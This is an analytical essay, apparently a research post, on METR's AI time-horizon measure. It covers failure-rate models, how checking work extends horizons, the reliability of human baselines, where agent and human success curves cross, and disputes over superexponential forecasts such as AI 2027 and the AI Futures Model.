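Here λ sets the scale and κ sets how the failure rate changes as the task goes on. When κ = 1 the rate is constant, as in Ord's model. When κ is below 1 the rate declines, so an agent that has got through the first hours is less likely to fail in the next one. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every AI model, and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. Ord noted that a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well, but he accepted the result and dropped the constant rate because κ was below 1 in every case.

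The difference is large for long tasks. With κ = 0.6 and a 16-hour horizon, an agent's chance of completing the 167-hour task is about 6% instead of 0.07%. The predicted ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.15, which is much closer to the measured ratios than 0.32.

But the failure rate can decline even if agents don't become more reliable as they work. Suppose half of the long tasks are easy for an agent and half are hard, with a constant failure rate on each kind. The agent fails most of the hard tasks early, so the tasks it is still working on are increasingly the easy ones. The average failure rate then declines even though the rate on each task stays the same. Hamilton's data can't distinguish between these explanations, or between his Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve, each of which fitted better for seven models. According to Ord, the 99% horizon under the Weibull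 is a twentieth of its length under the logistic.

The horizon can be finite even if the failure rate declines. Any success curve of this kind has the form p = exp(−R), where R is the failure rate added up over the whole length of the task. The 50% horizon is unbounded only if R stays below log 2, about 0.69, however long the task is, and the 80% horizon only if R stays below 0.22. With a constant failure rate, R grows in proportion to the task's length. With κ = 0.6, it grows as the length to the power of 0.6, which is slower but still eventually passes 0.69. On the curve that levels off at 60%, R never exceeds 0.51. R can stay limited in this way only if the failure rate falls fast enough that its total is finite even over an endless task.

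### Errors the agent can't undo

A common objection to an infinite horizon is that no agent can meet this condition. If every hour of work carries even a tiny chance ε of a mistake that the agent can't undo, a long enough task is almost certain to contain one, and the 50% horizon is at most (ln 2)/ε hours. One such mistake per 10,000 hours limits the horizon to about 6,900 hours, or three and a half working years.

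This is right as mathematics, but people make irreversible mistakes too. By the same reasoning, the best expert has a finite horizon, and an agent could match that expert without having an infinite one. The limit may also be too distant to matter. An agent that made one fatal mistake every 115,000 hours on average would have a 50% horizon of about 80,000 hours, which is a forty-year career. One person has no tasks longer than that, so it makes little difference whether the horizon is finite.

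The objection assumes that ε has a fixed minimum, but how many mistakes are irreversible depends partly on how the agent works. A programmer who saves every version of a program can undo almost any change, and one who tests a change on a copy of a database can't destroy the original. A surgeon or a negotiator has fewer such options. METR's tasks provide little evidence about how often agents make fatal mistakes, because very few of them heavily penalize a single error. Kwa and colleagues contrast this with chess, where one blunder can greatly reduce the chance of winning, and attribute their choice of tasks partly to the cost of collecting human baselines.

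The failures that Kwa and colleagues did examine were often reversible. They read 32 failed runs by o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. In 16 of them, it had abandoned the task too early, either submitting a nonsensical answer or not checking its answer, and in most of these it could presumably have gone on working. Only two runs failed because it kept repeating actions that did not work, compared with 12 of 31 for a GPT-4 model from 2023.

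### Long tasks and hard tasks

The objection and the argument for an infinite horizon rest on different explanations of why agents fail at long tasks. A task can take a long time because it has many steps, such as the million squarings, where each step is easy but one slip ruins the result. It can also take a long time because it is hard, as proving Fermat's Last Theorem was, and needs ideas or skills that few people have. If agents fail through slips, each extra hour adds risk and the success rate falls towards zero. If they fail for lack of skill, an agent with every skill people have would have no reason to fail more often on longer tasks, and its success curve could level off.

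In METR's data, task length and difficulty go together. The three-second task of picking out a shell script has one step and is easy, while the eight-hour task of making a trading program 30 times faster has many steps and needs expertise. Hamilton treats "task time/difficulty" as a single quantity because the two can't be separated using these tasks. A 16-hour horizon may therefore reflect an agent's consistency over many steps, its skill, or both, and the two could improve at different rates.

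Some evidence suggests that agents fail mostly from lack of skill rather than random slips. In METR's tests, GPT-5 mostly got the same result every time it repeated a task near its horizon, whereas random slips would have made it sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch also suggests this, since tasks in that range become up to 15 times longer without becoming much harder for AI. Neither result settles the question for tasks that take weeks, which give an agent many more chances to slip.

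### How checking changes the calculation

When the errors are slips, the best answer to the objection is that agents can check their work. Suppose a project has 20 stages that would each take a person eight hours, about a month of work, and an agent fails each stage 20% of the time. If one failed stage ruins the project, the agent succeeds 0.8^20 of the time, or about 1%.

Now suppose that a check after each stage catches 90% of errors and never raises a false alarm, and that the agent redoes the stage whenever the check finds an error. Out of 100 attempts at a stage, 80 are correct, 18 are wrong and caught, and 2 are wrong and missed. The agent repeats the 18 until the check accepts the result, so 2 in 82 accepted results are wrong, or 2.4%. The whole project now succeeds (80/82)^20 of the time, or about 61%, and the agent needs an average of only 1.22 attempts per stage.

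One check per stage lengthens the agent's horizon but leaves it bounded. The agent still fails at a constant rate per stage, though a lower one, so its chance of success falls to 50% after 28 stages instead of 3. To keep the success rate steady as projects grow, the agent has to check longer projects more thoroughly. If each additional check independently catches 90% of the errors that the others missed, k checks miss a fraction 0.1^k of the errors. A project with n stages then contains about 0.25 × n × 0.1^k undetected errors, and this number stays the same if k rises by one whenever n rises tenfold.

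| Stages | Human time | Checks per stage | Success with checks | Success without checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 160 hours | 1 | 61% | 1% |
| 200 | 1,600 hours | 2 | 61% | almost 0 |
| 2,000 | 16,000 hours | 3 | 61% | almost 0 |
| 20,000 | 160,000 hours | 4 | 61% | almost 0 |

So the number of independent checks per stage needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of stages. A project of 80 working years needs three more checks per stage than a one-month project. An agent that constantly makes mistakes can therefore have a success curve that levels off at about 60%, which gives it the unbounded 50% horizon that the objection rules out. With a few more checks per stage, it could reach 80% or 99% at every length.

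False alarms make little difference at this scale. If the check also rejected 10% of correct work, the 20-stage project would succeed 58% of the time instead of 61%, and the agent would need about 1.35 attempts per stage. False alarms matter more when there are many checks, because correct work has to pass all of them.

The assumption that redoing a stage helps matters more. The calculation treats every attempt as a fresh try with an 80% chance of success, but GPT-5's results suggest that many failures would simply happen again. In the extreme case, the 20% failure rate means that the agent can never do one stage in five and always succeeds at the rest. With perfect checks, it would then know where it is stuck, but the project would still succeed only 1% of the time. Checking therefore answers the objection about slips, but it can't supply missing skills. An agent that could do everything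 people can would have no such gaps, which is why the infinite-horizon argument needs that premise.

Checks also have to catch mistakes before they do damage. An agent can test a program and rewrite it, but it can't take back an email it has already sent to a customer. A long project with many irreversible steps needs a check before each one, and those checks have to predict what will happen instead of observing it.

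### When checks are independent

The logarithm depends on each check catching errors that the others miss. If three reviewers share a blind spot, a fourth with the same blind spot won't catch the errors they miss. Suppose every check available to the agent misses the same 1% of errors. However many checks it runs, about one accepted stage in 400 will be wrong, so its 50% horizon can't exceed about 280 stages. At eight hours each, that is a little over a year of work.

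Copies of one model reviewing each other's work are likely to share many blind spots because they have the same training. They may, for example, misread an instruction in the same way. Using another company's model may not help much, since Kwa and colleagues found that the successes of different models correlate at about 0.73 across METR's tasks. Some of that correlation arises because certain tasks are harder for every model, so it doesn't measure how often two models overlook the same error. But it gives little reason to treat a second model as a fully independent reviewer.

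Checks that don't rely on a model's judgement are more promising. A compiler rejects an invalid program whatever the agent believes about it, and tests written before the agent started aren't affected by its misunderstanding of the task. Experiments serve the same purpose in a laboratory. But these checks have gaps too. Bun's tests missed the regressions in the port because no test covered the behaviour that broke.

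Agents do worse where such feedback is missing or hard to get. Kwa and colleagues found that two of the hardest tasks for their length involved guessing a hidden mathematical function when each probe of it was costly. This weakness can shrink from one model to the next. Claude Opus 4.5 never solved one task from that group, but METR reported in March 2026 that Opus 4.6 solved it in 83% of its runs. Such a task still has an answer that is right or wrong when the agent submits it. With a research direction or a company's strategy, an agent can ask for more opinions before it commits, but these may all share the same mistake. The independent check is the result, which arrives only after the agent has done months of work.

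## How people score on the same scale

The argument for an infinite horizon is about an agent that matches people, so people's own scores matter. METR's method works for anyone with a record of successes and failures on tasks of known length. Kwa and colleagues applied it to their own contractors, counting failed attempts as failures, and got a 50% time horizon of about 90 minutes. In the same paper, OpenAI's o3 has a horizon of about 110 minutes, so by this measure AI had passed skilled people by 2025.

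Kwa and colleagues don't believe this. They had expected about eight hours, because METR paid contractors for up to eight hours on a task, and a person with x hours to spend should have a horizon of about x hours. METR sets a task's length to the geometric mean of the contractors' times. Those times are roughly log-normal (their logarithms follow a bell curve), so the geometric mean is about the same as the median. Half the people able to do an eight-hour task would therefore finish it within eight hours, and the rest would run out of time. On this reading, a person's horizon depends mostly on the time limit, and the same contractor with 80 paid hours might have a horizon ten times as long.

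The gap between 1.5 and eight hours has several causes, according to the paper. Contractors earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others, so a contractor who was stuck could earn more by guessing quickly or giving up and moving on to another task. This suited METR, which wanted as many successful attempts as possible for timing its tasks, but it made the attempts a poor test of what people can do. Some contractors lacked the expertise for their task. Others stopped for no clear reason, perhaps because they were interrupted or bored, and reviewers saw people give up on tasks that seemed within their ability.

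These are good reasons to doubt the figure, but METR does not make the same allowances for agents. In half of the failed o1 runs that Kwa and colleagues examined, o1 also gave up too early, and those runs count against it. They also acknowledge that some causes of human failure affect AI too, such as tasks that require guessing. So the human horizon under good conditions is probably well above 1.5 hours, but nobody has measured by how much.

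### What counting only successes does to the scale

METR avoids most of this trouble by setting task lengths from successful attempts only, but this can make tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose four people try a task. Two finish in 3 and 5 hours, and two are still stuck when their eight hours run out. METR's rule gives a length of √(3 × 5) = 3.9 hours. The two who failed would have needed more than eight hours each, so the geometric mean of all four times is at least (3 × 5 × 8 × 8)^(1/4) = 5.6 hours. If they had instead given up after ten minutes, we would learn almost nothing about the length from their attempts.

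Leaving out failed attempts causes the largest error for long tasks, which contractors often failed more than half the time. It hardly matters for tasks of up to 30 seconds, where people succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts. Kwa and colleagues therefore have less confidence in the estimated lengths of the longer tasks and expect them to be too low, which would make the horizons of strong agents too low as well.

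An "eight-hour task" on METR's scale is a task that took eight hours for those who finished it. A typical contractor given eight hours might well fail. When an agent succeeds on half of such tasks, it may already be doing better than the people whose times set the scale. Changing the lengths assigned to the tasks would move both horizons in the same direction, but it would not affect that comparison, because the agent and the people attempted the same tasks.

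### Where an agent's curve crosses people's

The human-relative horizon is the task length at which an agent's success curve crosses that of people attempting the same tasks. The agent is more reliable than people on tasks shorter than this and less reliable on longer ones. This measure is appealing because the 50% standard is arbitrary and has no connection to how often people succeed. If people finish only a fifth of the tasks of some length, it would be strange to demand that a "human-level" agent finish half. A fixed standard is still better for an employer who needs work done reliably and doesn't care how often people would manage it.

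With METR's logistic formula the crossing has an exact solution. Let h and β be the agent's 50% horizon and slope, and H and B those of people. The two curves give the same success rate at the length t* for which

log t* = (β log h − B log H)/(β − B)

METR's fit for its contractors has a 50% horizon (H) of 98 minutes and a slope (B) of about 0.56. GPT-5 has a longer 50% horizon of 137 minutes but a steeper slope of 0.84, so its success rate falls faster as tasks get longer. The fitted curves cross at about four and a half hours, where GPT-5 and the contractors both succeed 36% of the time, so GPT-5's human-relative horizon is about twice its 50% horizon.

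The table shows the success rates these fits predict, along with those for Claude Opus 4.5 and an imagined group of better-motivated contractors.

| Task length | METR's contractors | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Better-motivated contractors (imagined) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 74% | 86% | 85% | 82% |
| 1 hour | 57% | 67% | 71% | 74% |
| 4.5 hours | 36% | 36% | 51% | 62% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 16% | 33% | 50% |
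| 167 hours (a month) | 7% | 3% | 11% | 30% |

Opus 4.5 beats METR's contractors in every row. Its curve is very slightly steeper than theirs, so the two cross, but only at 444 billion minutes, or about 3.7 million working years. At that length, both curves predict a handful of successes in a million attempts. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model that METR had added to its chart a month earlier, has a human-relative horizon of 440 minutes.

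The last column assumes that well-motivated people would succeed on 50% of the 16-hour tasks instead of 22%. Their success on one-minute tasks stays the same, and the line in between is flatter, so they also do better on one-hour tasks. Compared with these people, Opus 4.5's human-relative horizon falls from 444 billion minutes to 35.9 minutes. It now ranks below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which has a horizon of 39.4 minutes, instead of above it. METR's own 50% horizon for Opus 4.5 is 4 hours 49 minutes in both cases.

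The analyst who worked out these figures warned against over-interpreting the 444 billion minutes, presented the stronger contractors as a hypothetical, and concluded that METR needs better human baselines. That seems right, since a modest and plausible change in how hard people try determines whether the agent is ahead for millions of years or for half an hour.

### Why the crossing point is unstable

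The instability arises because the two curves are nearly parallel. On a logistic curve, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) by a fixed factor. If people's odds fall slightly less with each doubling than the agent's do, the ratio of the agent's odds to theirs shrinks by a fixed percentage each time until the agent's advantage is gone.

Suppose an agent has twice people's odds of success on one-minute tasks. The task length at which their odds are equal then depends on how much of this advantage the agent loses each time task length doubles.

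| Advantage lost per doubling | Doublings until the curves cross | Human-relative horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6 | 1.6 hours |
| 5% | 13.5 | 195 hours, a little over a month |
| 4% | 17.0 | about a working year |
| 3% | 22.8 | 59 working years |
| 2% | 34.3 | 177,000 working years |
| 0% | never | unbounded |

Reducing the loss per doubling of task length from 5% to 3% raises the time horizon from a month to more than a career, and a few hundred tasks are too few to detect such a small change. GPT-5 starts with nearly five times the contractors' odds of success and loses about 18% per doubling. Opus 4.5 starts with about twice their odds but loses only 2% per doubling, so its enormous time horizon comes almost entirely from this slow decline.

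The slope is also the least reliable part of the fit. METR's original method estimates a separate slope for each agent. Nguyen and Fithian compared this with a version in which all AIs share one slope and differ only in overall ability, and the shared slope predicted results on held-out tasks better on 11 of 12 measures. Much of the difference in slope between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 may therefore be noise. If all agents did share one slope, and it were steeper than people's, the crossing with people's curve would move to longer tasks as agents improved but would always stay finite. If the shared slope were flatter than people's, even GPT-2 would overtake people on long enough tasks, which is absurd, so the formula can't be right for tasks that long.

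The curve for people is no better supported on long tasks. For its January suite, TH1.1, METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. A strong agent's curve crosses the human curve at or beyond these lengths, where a few contractors giving up early could change the human curve's slope.

If the slopes are equal and the agent starts ahead, the lines never meet. The agent is better than the reference group at every length, so it has no finite human-relative horizon. This is much easier to achieve than an unbounded 50% horizon, because the agent's slope only has to be as flat as people's. On METR's formula, an unbounded 50% horizon requires a slope of zero, meaning that longer tasks are no harder. An agent whose curve was identical to that of METR's contractors would match them at every length, and its 50% horizon would be 98 minutes.

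### Contractors and maintainers

The result also depends on who the people are. Kwa and colleagues found the 5- to 18-fold gap between contractors and maintainers on a few real issues from one of METR's own code repositories. Contractors, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 attempted some of the issues that the maintainers had fixed. Maintainers then graded the solutions from 0 to 1, reviewing them as they would a colleague's change.

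| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time and score | o1's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plotting step that stops with a missing-file error | 5 minutes | 81 minutes, 1 | 0.88 |
| A change to the weights in a statistical resampling step | 20 minutes | 113 minutes, 0.25 | 0 |
| Simple comments to add in ten Python files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes, 0.75 | 0 |

At the time, o1 had a 50% horizon of 39 minutes. All three issues in the table are shorter than that in maintainers' time, so o1 should have solved most of them, but it failed on two. In contractors' time, all three are longer than 39 minutes, so one would expect a mixed record. None of the three models completed the comments task in 30 runs, although it took a maintainer less than five minutes.

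Contractors often struggled because they didn't know the tools and had to look up what a program or a statistical method was, while the models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of a real codebase. So a contractor's time can predict a model's success even though they struggle with different things, but this relationship might not last as models improve. The evidence for it comes from a handful of issues in one repository.

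The same agent can therefore perform better than one group and worse than the other. Opus 4.5 does better than METR's contractors on the suite. At the ratios from this experiment, its horizon of nearly five hours corresponds to between 16 minutes and an hour of a maintainer's time. It would fail about half of the jobs of that size, a failure rate that would be unacceptable in a maintainer.

### Average professionals, the best experts and teams

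METR's contractors don't match any group that people usually mean by "human level". Kwa and colleagues think they are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which makes tasks look shorter. But they know less about each project than the average employee, which makes tasks look longer. An average professional would be slower than the contractors on an unfamiliar puzzle but faster on their own code. The fair comparison depends on whether the agent is meant to work as a freelancer or as a member of staff.

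Kwa writes in a note for METR that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would finish the tasks faster than the contractors did. Basing task lengths on their times would shorten every agent's horizon. The choice of people can have a large effect. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

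METR tried to give each contractor tasks in their own field, while an agent attempts the tasks in every field. The contractors' curve therefore combines results from software engineers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists. Probably none of them could match that curve alone, but an agent could do so without being better than the right specialist on any single task.

A team would score higher still, even without dividing the work. Suppose four contractors attempt the same 4.5-hour task separately, each with a 36% chance of success, and someone can tell which of them got it right. If their results are independent, at least one succeeds 83% of the time. On METR's curve for contractors, four tries raise the 50% horizon from 98 minutes to about 33 hours. The real gain would be smaller, because some tasks are too hard for everyone, and agents can make repeated attempts too. Still,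 a group of fairly unreliable people can reliably do much longer tasks than any of them could alone. Members of real teams also have different skills and check each other's work.

Claims about unbounded horizons depend on comparisons with different groups of people. Kwa and colleagues' argument for an infinite horizon requires an agent that matches the best expert in every field, not just an average professional.

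An agent has an unbounded human-relative horizon if it does at least as well as the chosen group at every task length. This is a modest standard if the group is METR's contractors working under METR's pay scheme, and Opus 4.5 nearly met it with a 50% horizon of less than five hours. The standard is much higher if the group is the maintainers of a large project, and no one has measured a success curve for such maintainers.

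To claim that an agent could carry out projects of any length, we would need to compare it with a team that knows the project, because such teams complete most projects that take several years. METR's scale is a poor guide to this comparison because, as Kwa's note for METR points out, all of its tasks are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months involves collaboration. Kwa asks whether an agent with a three-year horizon could replace one person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or do that person's job with no help at all. He says there is no right answer, since none of the tasks involve repeated exchanges with a person.

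## What an unbounded horizon implies for the growth trend

AI time horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019, with each doubling taking about as long as the one before. An exponential curve eventually passes any length, but it is finite on every date. So if an agent that matches people at everything has an unbounded horizon, and such an agent will exist on some date, the horizon must overtake every exponential, however steep, before that date. Some forecasters therefore expect superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. In one prominent model, the strength of this effect can make the difference between AI taking over all the coding at an AI company in 2028 and around 2050.

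### Doublings that keep getting shorter

The simplest superexponential curve makes every doubling take the same fraction d of the time that the previous one took. If the first doubling takes T months, the second takes dT, the third d²T, and n doublings together take

T + dT + d²T + … + d^(n−1)T = T(1 − d^n)/(1 − d)

If the horizon's first doubling takes T months, and each later doubling takes d times as long as the one before, the growth trend depends on d. When d is below 1, the doubling times form a geometric series that sums to T/(1 − d) months, so the horizon grows without bound within that time. When d is 1, growth is exponential, and when d is above 1, it is slower than exponential.

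Suppose the horizon is 16 hours today and the next doubling takes four months. A month of work (167 hours) is then 3.4 doublings away, a year (2,000 hours) is 7, and a century is 13.6.

| Fraction d | Months to a one-month horizon | Months to a one-year horizon | Months to a 100-year horizon | Months until the horizon is unbounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.5 | 28 | 54 | never |
| 0.95 | 12.7 | 24 | 40 | 80 |
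| 0.9 | 12.0 | 21 | 30 | 40 |
| 0.85 | 11.3 | 18 | 24 | 27 |

The curves are hard to tell apart at first. After a year, the horizon would be 128 hours with d = 1 and 167 hours with d = 0.9, and METR's estimates are too imprecise to distinguish the two. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the difference comes late. With d = 0.9, the horizon takes 30 months to grow from 16 hours to a century, and only ten more to reach infinity.

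The date when the horizon becomes unbounded is very sensitive to d when d is close to 1. With T still at four months, the horizon becomes unbounded in 200 months if d = 0.98 and in 400 months if d = 0.99, a difference of almost 17 years.

### What the data up to 2025 could show

In METR's 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues tested a curve of this general kind, a hyperbola, which becomes infinite on a finite date. They fitted it to the horizons of models released up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted better. They left superexponential growth out of their forecasts because including it would have relied on their prior beliefs.

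The test rules out less than it may seem to. Solving the sum above for the horizon after t months gives

h(t) = h₀ × (1 − (1 − d)t/T)^(log 2/log d)

where h₀ is the horizon at the start. With d = 0.5 the exponent is −1 and the curve is a simple hyperbola, on which each doubling takes half as long as the previous one. With d = 0.9 the exponent is about −6.6, and the curve bends much more gently. A poor fit for the hyperbola is evidence against an infinity just ahead, but it says little about d = 0.9 or 0.95.

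In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal fitted two curves, each with three parameters, to METR's 11 data points. The best-fitting version of the shrinking-doubling curve had d at about 0.92 and a first doubling of 4.6 months, and its horizon reached infinity before 2030. The other curve also sped up, but more slowly, and put the horizon at a few months in 2030. The difference in how well they fitted was negligible, so the data gave little basis for choosing between them.

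### The dispute over AI 2027

titotal's target was the forecasting model behind AI 2027, a widely read scenario from April 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. The model's two main forecasters each gave about 40% probability to a curve with d = 0.9, starting from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling of 4.5 months. By the formula, this curve reaches infinity after 45 months, even before the model's separate allowance for AI speeding up research.

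The starting horizon doesn't appear in T/(1 − d), so the horizon becomes infinite on the same date whether the curve starts at 15 minutes or at a nanosecond. When a Reddit user reran the simulation with a start of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the arrival dates for a superhuman coder still peaked in 2026, with a median of 2035. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, getting from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes alone would take more than 13 years.

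A forecaster can defend the curve, despite its implausible nanosecond horizons, as an approximation that holds only over a limited range, as titotal acknowledged, but then needs a reason for choosing this approximation. AI 2027 suggested that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be about half as hard as going from one hour to one week, because year-long tasks need few skills that week-long ones don't. Each step is about six doublings, and 0.9⁶ is 0.53, so the claim matches d = 0.9. titotal doubted the claim because an amateur can do many week-long jobs by following tutorials, while a year-long job takes someone with years of experience, and because AI models have far more examples of short tasks to train on.

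The authors had also appealed to the infinite-horizon argument, but with reservations, since people's own success rates keep falling as tasks get longer.

Eli Lifland, one of the two forecasters, replied for himself and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario. They paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes, dropped one of their arguments for superexponential growth, and agreed that a graph they had shared did not represent the model. They also conceded that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, though they found titotal's alternative less plausible if growth is superexponential at all. They maintained their main conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and said the chance would be much lower, but still above 10%, without the superexponential curve.

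Their best argument was that superexponential growth becomes more likely as horizons get longer. Going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks seems much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks, but the comparison between weeks and days is less clear. Lifland therefore changed the model so that the speed-up could begin later. This is more plausible than a fixed d from the start, but it is less tied to the evidence, because METR's measurements up to then would not show when the speed-up begins.

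### Effective compute instead of months

In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the AI 2027 forecast in December 2025, each doubling of the horizon needs a smaller increase in effective compute than the one before. Effective compute is the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so a better algorithm counts as more compute. The parameter for this shrinkage, which Kwa calls the "doubling difficulty growth factor", applies to effective compute and not directly to calendar time.

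For example, Kwa assumes in his forecasting that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year, or about 2.35-fold in four months. If the next doubling of the horizon needs that 2.35-fold increase, and each later doubling needs 0.9 times as much growth as the one before on a logarithmic scale, then the infinite series of doublings needs 2.35¹⁰, or roughly 5,000, times today's effective compute. At a steady rate this takes 40 months, as before. If AI speeds up research so that effective compute grows twice as fast on the logarithmic scale, it takes 20 months, and if growth falls to half the rate it takes 80.

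So the same d is compatible with very different dates. Slower growth in computing power could outweigh its effect for years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that horizons grow in proportion to compute and uses OpenAI's projection of its compute. On that basis, a one-month horizon at 80% success arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies.

The parameter d still matters more than almost anything else in the model. Kwa wrote in his note for METR that it can move the date of the first automated coder between 2028 and 2050, and that there is little data on it. At the default settings, raising d from 0.92 to 1, which makes the trend a plain exponential, moved the model's date for superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. Kokotajlo preferred d below 1 "on theoretical grounds". Switching to a plain exponential while keeping his other settings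 delayed his date for the automated coder by five years, to 2034. With the faster doubling time of about four months seen since 2024, even the plain exponential gave 2030. Much of the superexponential curve's effect on his forecast therefore depended on the choice of present doubling time.

Kwa's response was to leave the horizon out. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and none of them describes a time horizon. The share f of AI research tasks that AI can do follows a logistic curve in effective compute E:

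f = σ(v(log E − log E₅₀))

E₅₀ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly that share rises. In Kwa's range for v, going from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. The share approaches 100% but never reaches it, so the model has no equivalent of an unbounded horizon. Its median date for 99% automation is still late 2032, with research output 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. Kwa built the model in about 15 hours and called most of its parameters educated guesses, so the date deserves little weight. But the model shows that very rapid progress doesn't require any quantity to become infinite, whereas the horizon forecasts had combined the two.

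### A bend or a jump

The argument for superexponential growth requires the horizon to become unbounded, which some people reject. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that even a superintelligence is a finite system, so its horizon might rise to 10,000 years but would always be finite. One of the blog's authors agreed that exponential trends are generally far more common than superexponential ones, but said the METR trend should be superexponential.

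Even if the horizon does become unbounded, the trend need not bend early enough for anyone to see it. Take an agent whose success rate on very long tasks levels off at a floor c, with the rest following METR's logistic curve:

p = c + (1 − c) × 16/(16 + t)

While the floor c is below 0.5, the 50% horizon is 16/(1 − 2c) hours. Suppose c rises by one percentage point a month.

| Month | Floor c | 50% horizon |
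|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 16 hours |
| 20 | 20% | 27 hours |
| 40 | 40% | 80 hours |
| 45 | 45% | 160 hours |
| 49 | 49% | 800 hours |
| 50 | 50% | unbounded |

The agent's floor improves steadily, but the horizon takes 40 months to grow fivefold and then becomes unbounded ten months later. For most of that time, the horizon grows more slowly than METR's historical trend. Extrapolating from the first 40 months would give a horizon of about 120 hours in month 50. When the 50% horizon becomes unbounded, the 80% horizon is still only about 11 hours.

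The change could also come in a single step. Companies release new models every few months, and a model with a floor of 45% might have a successor with a floor of 55%. The 50% horizon would then go from 160 hours to unbounded between two points on METR's chart, with no bend in the earlier points. A new training method that let agents learn on the job might cause such a jump.

The argument from infinity assumes that human-level AI will arrive and concludes that the trend has to speed up before then. It can't be used to predict when human-level AI will arrive, though it is also easy to mistake for a reason to expect it sooner. AI that speeds up AI research would be such a reason, because it is a mechanism for faster progress. The argument should even lengthen the forecast of anyone who had thought a one-year horizon would be enough for human-level AI, since the horizon now has further to go.

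Horizons have grown faster since 2024, but this may not be the start of the predicted bend. Kokotajlo considered that reading in December 2025 and leaned against it, partly because other benchmark trends had sped up too, though nobody expects them to become infinite. AI companies had also begun spending much more on reinforcement learning in 2024, and they could not keep increasing that spending at the same pace. Growth was even faster over the next few months. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the longest 50% horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier, or one doubling every two months. But the interval for Opus 4.6 is consistent with anything from almost no growth to nearly four doublings in that time, so the estimate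 can't distinguish a bend in the trend from measurement noise.

### Thresholds short of infinity

Many forecasters avoid the question of whether the horizon becomes infinite because the event they want to date comes earlier. The AI Futures Project's main milestone is the automated coder, an AI that the leading AI company would keep if it had to choose between it and all its human software engineers. The company's software projects last months or years, so an agent with a long but finite horizon might do them all.

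People disagree widely about how long a time horizon is enough. One of the AI 2027 forecasters put the necessary 80% horizon at a month and a half, and Lifland put it at ten years. Lifland later defended a figure of about 130 years for the AI Futures Model. In December 2025, Kokotajlo asked whether a month would be enough or whether it would take 100 years. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he cut his requirement from three years to one because of Opus 4.6's performance. His median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly for that reason.

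Whether growth is exponential or superexponential makes little difference for a one-month threshold, but it matters more for longer ones. In the earlier example, which starts at 16 hours and first doubles in four months, exponential growth reaches a one-month threshold in 13.5 months, and superexponential growth with d = 0.9 reaches it in 12. The gap grows to seven months for a one-year threshold and to 25 months for a threshold of 130 years.

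But the choices of d and threshold aren't independent. If a year-long task needs few skills beyond those for a month-long one, horizons should grow quickly at that length, and a long horizon is less impressive than it sounds. This would justify both a lower d and a higher threshold. If every doubling is equally hard, a one-year horizon represents much more ability, and a lower threshold makes sense. Kokotajlo said that switching to his own exponential scenario would change how he interprets horizon lengths, so he wasn't sure he should keep the same threshold. Forecasts that vary one of these numbers and hold the other fixed, as most of the comparisons above do, probably exaggerate the effect.

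By August, the forecasters had lost confidence in the approach. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They added that disagreements about superexponential growth could lead to very different predictions. Their new preferred method extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they estimate how quickly the uplift minus 1 doubles, and continue the trend until uplift reaches the level they expect of an automated coder. An uplift of 1.5 would become 2 after one doubling, then 3, then 5. This method still needs a threshold, but uplift directly measures the effect on engineers' work, so forecasters don't have to infer that effect from a test score.

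### The forecasts of November 2026

The project's latest forecast relies on a measured change in the pace of research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress substantially. By their definition, AI reaches this level roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%.

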